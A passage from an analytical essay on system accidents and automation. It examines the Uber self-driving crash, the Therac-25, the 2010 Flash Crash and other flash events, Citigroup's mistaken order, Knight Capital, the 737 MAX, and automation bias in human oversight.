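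Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

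The labels, the rules and these human decisions explain the crash without reference to any aims of the car's own, so it was an agentless accident. Whether it was also a system accident is harder to decide. The investigators described the classifier's outputs but not how Uber had built it, though classifiers of this kind are normally trained networks. Ignoring an object's earlier positions whenever its label changes does little harm if the label rarely changes. Here it kept changing, and the rule's designers seem not to have allowed for that. This was an unplanned interaction between the rule and a classifier that was probably learned.

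The other side was ordinary code, which Uber could repair without interpreting any learned weights. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake to make a collision less severe. It then reran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have classified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is limited evidence for the new rules, because that version included other changes, and the better classification may explain much of the improvement.

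The designers should also have foreseen the danger, though perhaps not how the labels and the rules would combine. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had met people crossing roads away from crosswalks and had trained for it. Yet the designers had not provided for such pedestrians in the software.

### Ordinary code and ordinary procurement

A network can also make a program simpler. Suppose a company sorts its mail with 3,000 hand-written rules, many of them exceptions to other rules. The rules form about 4.5 million pairs, any of which might conflict. Replacing them with a network that assigns each letter to one of ten departments eliminates all those pairs. The network can then affect the rest of the program only through its ten possible outputs, an arrangement engineers call a narrow interface.

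That protection depends on the rest of the program handling any sequence of outputs. In Tempe the interface had only four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and unknown), but ten labels in a row allow more than a million sequences, and the rules failed on one in which the label kept changing.

Hand-written code can also hide dangerous interactions. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections that the operator finished within that time. The screen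 showed the right prescription, but the patient received the strong beam with no target in its path. An earlier model had the same software fault, but separate hardware locks had prevented overdoses.

Parts of a program can interact in unplanned ways without any learned component, but learning may still make a difference. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the Tyler fault by practising the keystrokes. Programmers could then find the lines of code responsible, but they can't trace a chatbot's flattery to specific lines in the same way.

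In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames military accidents on how armed forces buy and develop software. The American military has typically fixed the requirements first, had contractors build the system, and let its future users test it only near the end, when changing the design is too expensive. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew reported that the aircraft was descending. The altitude readings from the ship's combat system correctly showed it climbing, but the display did not indicate whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings. An engineer with combat experience on similar ships had pushed for such an indicator during development.

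Ding gives a similar explanation for two later cases. Confusing touch-screen controls on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, although exercises had shown that the Patriot was poor at telling friend from foe. By contrast, the developers of the software that the US Air Force used to plan the 2021 Kabul airlift had regular feedback from its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, they fixed it within 12 hours.

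These cases are good evidence that many software hazards are known, or easy to find, long before an accident, but they don't rule out Perrow's explanation. Ding accepts that it fits one of the Patriot shootdowns, in which radars operating close together produced false missile tracks, a problem developers would have struggled to discover. Ding also grants that poor development can make a system complex. As far as Ding describes them, the cases don't involve learned components, so they aren't evidence of whether a network would have made the accidents more or less likely.

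### Perrow's theory applied to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) makes the boldest claim, that AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents and that many may be even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. The argument from opacity is reasonable, but much of the supporting evidence is not specific to AI. An estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code describes the software industry in general, so it applies to hand-written programs too. The past accidents it cites are mostly analogies, such as false alarms in America's nuclear forces and the Patriot shootdowns. Maas also counts cases where nobody can tell which part failed as common-mode failures, but that is a problem of opacity rather than shared causes.

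Maas's more original point is that operators may not recognize a near miss in an AI system, and so may get few warnings to learn from. Maas expects less trouble where people act slowly on a model's output, as in criminal sentencing. Maas also calls the proposed remedies largely speculative.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that a normal accident involving AI will eventually happen, although they expect no fatal risks soon. They consider AI complex because people can't interpret neural networks and because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. But a system can have many parts without being interactively complex. A litre of air has far more molecules than GPT-3 has parameters, yet a simple law predicts its pressure. They also write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow classed it as an avoidable accident. They considered the AI of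 their time loosely coupled because few systems connected one model to another, but companies now routinely call language models in sequence.

The best evidence in these three works that learning can make software more complex is a case that Williams and Yampolskiy describe. Adaptive controllers, which came into use in the 1970s and 1980s, keep adjusting their own model of the machine they control. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again, which engineers call bursting. While the machine ran smoothly, its signals varied too little for the controller to estimate its model correctly, so the estimates drifted until control failed. The oscillation then supplied the varied signals that corrected the estimates. A controller with fixed settings can't fail in this way, so learning created a new interaction rather than just moving an old one.

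Williams and Yampolskiy's method for rating new systems relies much more on judgement. An analyst scores coupling and complexity, and a table converts the scores into a risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. They concede that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective". They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner's movements could do at most about $200 of damage, and later added a footnote about a similar robot that had become tangled in a sleeping person's hair until paramedics came. They also reviewed 92 reported AI incidents and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. This suggests that most incidents are accidents, but it doesn't show how many came from interacting failures.

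### What to measure

Training hides connections that a programmer would have had to write down, and bursting shows that it can also create new ones. Whether it adds more connections than it removes probably depends on what the network replaces. None of these works makes a fair comparison, which would need two versions of the same system that perform about equally well, one using hand-written rules for a task and the other a trained network.

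Engineers would make perhaps 100 changes to each version, such as updating a component, removing an input or feeding in a faulty reading. Before each change, they would list the other parts they expected it to affect. They would then measure the share of changes that had an effect nobody had listed. If that share were 5% with the rules and 20% with the network, training would have raised interactive complexity. If the shares were equal but the network's surprises came from retraining and data instead of code, training would have moved the complexity without increasing it. The engineers should also record how long they take to explain each surprise, because Perrow's theory concerns interactions that operators can't understand in time.

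This experiment would work for credit scoring, which people can do tolerably well with rules, but not for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write rules that do it as well as a network. For such tasks, the evidence has to come from incidents in use. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose that developers and users of advanced AI models report adverse events in a structured form, as people in healthcare and transport have long done. To provide that evidence, each report would need to record which version of each component was running and whether investigators had traced the harm to one fault or several. Someone would also have to count the systems in use to work out the accident rate.

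Existing records fall far short of this. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main points inconsistent definitions of AI incidents, detection that comes too late and inadequate documentation of deployed systems.

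## What stopped the 2010 Flash Crash and later flash events

Financial exchanges are an exception to this poor record-keeping because they log every order and trade, often to the millisecond. Investigators could therefore reconstruct the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in great detail. They still disagree about its cause, but how it ended is clearer. Only some of the things that limited the damage were safeguards designed for that purpose.

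### The afternoon of 6 May

Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with share prices already falling, the American fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The firm owned shares and wanted a position that would gain if they fell further. The program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

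High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the first contracts. So did long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market. High-frequency traders rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling too, often to one another. According to the joint report, in 14 seconds shortly before the market's low, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

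By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had a separate collapse. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to normal prices.

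### How a volume target can speed up selling

Tying sales to volume normally protects the seller, because a large order moves the price less in a busy market. But volume includes every trade, even repeated resales of the same contract.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does. In the first minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume is 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the second minute. If fast traders instead resell each contract five times within the minute, each contract adds six trades to the volume. The first 900 contracts then add 5,400 to the volume, which brings the total to 15,400, and the program sells 1,386 in the second minute. This table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute in three cases.

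| Minute | Each contract trades once | Each trades 6 times | Each trades 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |

If each contract trades *m* times a minute, the program's selling pace levels off at 900 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute. That is about 989 if each contract trades once a minute and 1,957 if each trades six times. If *m* is above 11.1, the pace rises every minute until the program has sold everything or something interrupts it.

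The real traders did not resell at a steady rate, and other people's trading also rose as prices fell. But the example shows why high volume was a poor guide for the program. Resales raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

### What limited the damage

The market-wide circuit breakers that regulators had built for crashes did not trigger during the 2010 Flash Crash. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses a system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. These circuit breakers paused trading in American shares only if the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by at least 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Mary Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest.

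The five-second pause came from a different mechanism, which the Chicago exchange had designed to interrupt chain reactions of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger another. The exchange's software pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then sets the new price.

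The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, since the price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes and began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. But Aldrich and colleagues found that the market's data feed also changed at about the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have held back because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they knew which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to cause it.

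Prices recovered even though Waddell & Reed's program kept selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45. According to the exchange, it completed the order in about 20 minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven. It therefore sold about twice as fast while prices recovered as it had while they fell.

So enough buyers must have come back to absorb the faster selling. No important news explained the drop, and anyone could see what the same shares had cost ten minutes earlier, so the low prices looked like bargains. Nobody had designed this limit on the fall, and it works only if people have a good independent idea of what something is worth and are still in the market to buy it. Schapiro said some firms had withdrawn after prices fell quickly, perhaps because their risk models rated the market as too dangerous. Withdrawing protected each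 firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

Other safeguards may also have interfered with one another. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price moved too far, to give its staff time to find buyers. Some people thought this attracted buyers, while others thought it sent sell orders to exchanges that were still trading automatically. Just before the steepest fall, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third because they believed its systems were faulty, which it denied. Perrow lists multiple interacting controls among the signs of a complex system.

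Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, worth roughly $300 million. These firms could not absorb the 75,000 contracts for sale, so the price had to fall until other buyers came in. But their small holdings also limited their losses, which made it less likely that one of them would fail and take others with it. Each firm had chosen its own limit without the whole market in mind.

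After trading ended, the exchanges cancelled the trades at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. They already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, but they agreed on the 60% figure only that evening. The cutoff for a $40 share was $16, so someone who sold one for $17 did not get it back. Triggered stop-loss orders were filled at whatever bids remained, and many of the worst prices came from placeholder bids of a penny, which professional traders had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Cancellation did nothing to stop the fall. It could even discourage the buyers a falling market needs, because a person who buys very cheaply cannot know whether the trade will stand.

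The rest of the economy was unharmed, mainly because little in it depended on share prices at 2:47 that afternoon. The Dow closed down 3.2%, as it might on an ordinary bad day. Many funds' own shares had traded at absurd prices, but fund companies valued their holdings at closing prices, as usual. American share trades also took three business days to settle at that time, so the exchanges could cancel them before shares and money changed hands. This delay provided slack, although nobody had chosen it as protection against a flash crash.

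### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staff blamed the combination of an already nervous market and a very large order sold without regard to price. In a response reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, the exchange objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that more than half of the order was sold while prices were rising, and that the order made up less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline.

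These figures fit the regulators' account. A program that follows the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume jumps. If volume doubles, 9% of the old figure is only 4.5% of the new one. Total volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders are reselling the same contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought in the minutes before the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, so it could account for most or all of that gap.

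Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade for that day and the previous three, with codes for over 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. They found that the second-by-second link between prices and these accounts' holdings did not change during the crash, although it did for slower intermediaries. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price fell further. Their programs seem to have behaved in the crisis much as they did on a quiet day, so there was no broken component. This fits Leveson and colleagues' argument that a system made of reliable parts can be unsafe.

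*The Flash Crash*, a third paper of that name, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, offers another possible reason why the order did so much damage. Arbitrageurs normally buy from sellers on one exchange and resell to buyers on the others. If they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers on its own exchange. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes prices for the same asset drifting apart between exchanges seconds before they plunged. This happened with the E-mini and the fund that follows the same index, and with the 31 shares that crashed hardest. The shares whose prices drifted apart first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because the turmoil that caused the crash could also have driven the arbitrageurs away.

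In 2015 American prosecutors alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London, had helped cause the crash. He had spoofed the market, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his fake sell orders on 6 May were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

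The case that Sarao caused the crash is weak. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and had kept them at least three or four price steps away from the best available price. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of waiting orders on several days and found that imbalances so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. The court found that Sarao had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, only one of which was the day of the Flash Crash.

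Firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of comparable trades a year without trouble, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, an essay that likens modern markets to a nuclear power plant. Aldrich and colleagues nevertheless find the regulators' explanation sufficient. In their simulation, a large sell order in an unsettled market produces a flash crash without any news. A crash becomes more likely as fast traders who use up other people's orders outnumber ordinary investors. The simulation shows that the explanation could be right, but nobody can rerun the day without the order, and researchers have never seen the code of most of the programs involved.

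If the regulators are right, the Flash Crash was probably a system accident, because an ordinary order, a volatile market and fast traders' habits combined in a way nobody had foreseen. If the crash also required Sarao's orders, it would be an unintended result of misuse, because he meant only to move prices slightly for profit. Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen a crash.

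### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

A similar event hit the market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, on 15 October 2014. Five agencies reported on it in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The interest rate on ten-year bonds moved over a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, and the agencies found no clear single cause, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The wildest trading lasted 12 minutes. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) adds that for six minutes banks offered few prices or none, while high-frequency firms were often on both sides of the same trade. As in 2010, heavy trading did not mean there were plenty of willing buyers and sellers. Trading volume set a record that day, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics.

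The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day on 7 October 2016 and quickly regained most of the loss. *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, again attributes the fall to several factors: few sterling dealers were working at that hour, some traders had to sell pounds to hedge options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a fixed price), and stop-loss orders added to the selling. Salmon (2017), in the Bank of England speech *Market Functioning*, points out that human traders pulled back as well as automated ones. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also found that banks and other dealers made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market.

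Both prices recovered because buyers and sellers returned, which makes their return the most dependable item on the 2010 list, but it doesn't protect everyone. BBC News' *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reports that the BIS found no significant losses among traders. But BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* reports that the British retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, about 5% of its net profit. A price that lasts two minutes can still trigger a contract, which isn't undone when the price recovers.

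The BIS concluded in its full report on the pound that flash events have generally been short and without immediate consequences for financial stability. This is partly a matter of definition, because people call a crash a flash crash only if prices bounce back. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6% in a day, and many investors were following programs under which they sold more futures as prices fell. The index took about two years to regain its earlier high. Estimates of how bad automated selling can get should therefore include 1987 as well as flash events.

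### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Designed controls stopped most of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022, when a London trader at the American bank Citigroup tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking regulator, describes the incident.

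The trader normally built such orders with another tool, but it was out of service. The trader then checked the order's value in a field that usually multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was also unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field showed minus 58 million, and the trader saw the number they expected. Like the indicator for the relief valve at Three Mile Island, this field did not measure what its user thought it did. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

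A window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which the trader was able to override without reading them all. One came from a limit on the value of the whole basket, but because the price data was missing, the warning showed only that the value could not be found, and it appeared near the bottom of the list. The other 65 warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and these stopped more than half of the order by value.

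| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| The order the trader intended | $58 million |
| The order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Orders that reached the selling algorithm | $196 billion |
| Orders the algorithm's own controls suspended | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to sell until the trader cancelled | about $33 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The FCA's figures differ slightly, with $255 billion blocked and $189 billion reaching the algorithm. By either set of figures, automatic controls stopped over 90% of the mistaken order, but what got through was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

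Much of the remaining protection came from the algorithm's design, which spread the sales over the rest of the day and gave the trader about 15 minutes to find the mistake. The notice describes one common method that sets the pace of sales by past trading volume at that hour. A program using this method cannot speed up in response to its own sales, as Waddell & Reed's could.

Human monitoring contributed almost nothing. The team that normally watched the algorithm was off for a public holiday, and the person covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out most of its alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error only while checking a different trade that a junior colleague had entered.

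Several small failures coincided in this case, which supports Perrow's view. But it could also support the view of Kroll and colleagues, because the regulator had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order, and the bank's New York desk had had such a limit for about nine years.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

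On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. Crypto exchanges automatically liquidate, or close, such a bet when its losses use up most of the trader's collateral. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which can push the price down far enough to liquidate the next trader. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of liquidations within a day.

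Most of the limits from 2010 were weaker or absent here. No pause covered all the exchanges, and the exchanges generally let the forced sales stand. Buyers returned, but prices only partly recovered, because this time there was real bad news. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. This resembles the breakdown in arbitrage that Menkveld and Yueshen describe. Some traders were using USDe as collateral, so Binance liquidated them at a price that applied almost nowhere else. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Other traders lost their bets when the price hit bottom and gained nothing from the recovery.

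## Automation that acts faster than its operators can correct it

If Citigroup's algorithm had sold everything at once, the trader would have found the mistake too late to cancel anything. A machine can be tightly coupled to its supervisors as well as to another machine.

The margin for human correction is the time until harm becomes irreversible, minus the time people need to notice the fault, understand it and act. Suppose a stuck valve will flood a switch room in ten minutes. If the staff need four minutes to notice, five to work out which valve is stuck and two to close it, the margin is minus one minute. When the margin is negative, oversight is nominal, because the people in charge cannot prevent the harm however competent they are.

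A designer can widen the margin by slowing the machine down, making its actions reversible for longer or improving the alarms. The designer can also add a stop control that is safe to use whatever the fault is, so that operators can use it before they understand the fault. If the staff could shut off all the water at once, they would have four minutes to spare.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router ran out of control on 1 August 2012.

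The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight's procedures did not require a second person to do so.

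When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag and ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

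Knight could not reverse most of the trades, because the exchanges cancelled only those in six stocks. People therefore could not correct any single trade in time and could only limit how many more followed. They had a much better chance to intervene earlier that morning, when a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails began at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

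Senior staff noticed a large position building at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. If the whole position built up in that account at a steady rate, it passed the limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff would not have needed to understand the fault to disconnect the router.

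Other firms were mostly spared, for reasons that had little to do with Knight's controls. Much of Knight's loss was a gain for the traders on the other side, although the SEC notes that some people got worse prices. Knight's purchases and short sales were almost equal in value, so a general rise or fall in share prices would have added little to its losses. Knight sold the unwanted positions to Goldman Sachs, and within days a group of investors put in $400 million, so the firm could meet its obligations. If it had failed to pay, the loss would have begun to spread to the clearing house, which guarantees trades, and to the clearing house's other members.

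*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post by the finance professor Varma, identifies three failures: leaving the old code in place in 2003, not retesting it in 2005 and not checking the update in 2012. None of them alone would have caused the loss, and nobody at Knight foresaw the combination or understood it in time, so this was a system accident. It was also easy to prevent. The SEC says that a simple double-check could have found the server that the update missed. If "system accident" should cover only accidents that good management could not have prevented, Knight's was a management failure.

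Varma also disputes the SEC's view that the router needed its own controls, and compares this to making every routine in a program recheck the user's password. The comparison isn't very persuasive, because a second password check would repeat a check on the input, whereas comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would test whether the router itself was working. The fault was in the router, and Knight could not have caught it at any later point.

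### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it activated again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches.

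Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that a recently replaced sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The false reading set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The automated system MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the regulator's agreement, so the crew did not know it existed.

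Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They did not mention having to switch off the motor in their report to the maintenance staff.

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots responding to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to mistaken activations, but not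 to the sensor failure that would cause them, which would also set off other alarms. Those alarms lengthen the time pilots need to understand what is happening.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. At the average death toll of the two crashes that happened, that would be about 2,600 deaths.

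On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. One of its sensors had failed soon after it left the ground. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the new instructions said, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had managed the engines' thrust and the stabiliser properly. The NTSB may be right, but the failure of two professional crews to do this showed how much Boeing had asked of them.

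Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. In the version that returned to service, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower the pilots.

The first crash is hard to classify. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and their lead investigator said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, which suggests a system accident. But the House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing had therefore considered the central link, from one bad sensor to a dive, even if it underestimated the danger. That points to a component failure accident. By the second crash, Boeing and the FAA knew the whole sequence, so calling that crash a system accident is much less plausible.

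The harm from the two crashes and from Knight's loss was also limited in different ways. The number of people on board capped the deaths in each crash, and a dive in one aircraft did not affect the others. But every MAX had the same software, so the total number of deaths depended on how long the fleet kept flying. The pilots had only seconds to respond, but regulators had 132 days between the crashes, far more than they needed to ground the fleet, and chose not to. Knight's loss could be covered with money, which investors were willing to supply once they knew how much was needed.

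### Why people get the hardest interventions

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people so often fail when they have to step in for a machine. Designers automate work because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators do the rest, including taking over when something happens that the designers did not plan for.

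Operators are often badly prepared to take over from automation. Manual skills fade without practice. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand knows its recent history, while someone who steps in needs time to learn it. Even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour without missing some. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it as long as it can, using up much of the margin before anyone knows there is a problem. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

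Flying became much safer as it became more automated. Bainbridge's argument is about the failures that remain, not the overall accident rate. It implies that a company cannot make a dangerous system safe just by putting a person in charge of it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%. Speed did not cause these errors, since a mammogram does not change while someone looks at it, and extra time is of little use to a checker who has already accepted the machine's answer.

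The other study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), examined whether doctors' skills faded after four Polish clinics began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in workload or patients might explain some of the drop.

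Human checking can still help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, so a human check adds most where the checker has information the machine lacks.

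### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should attack a target and how.

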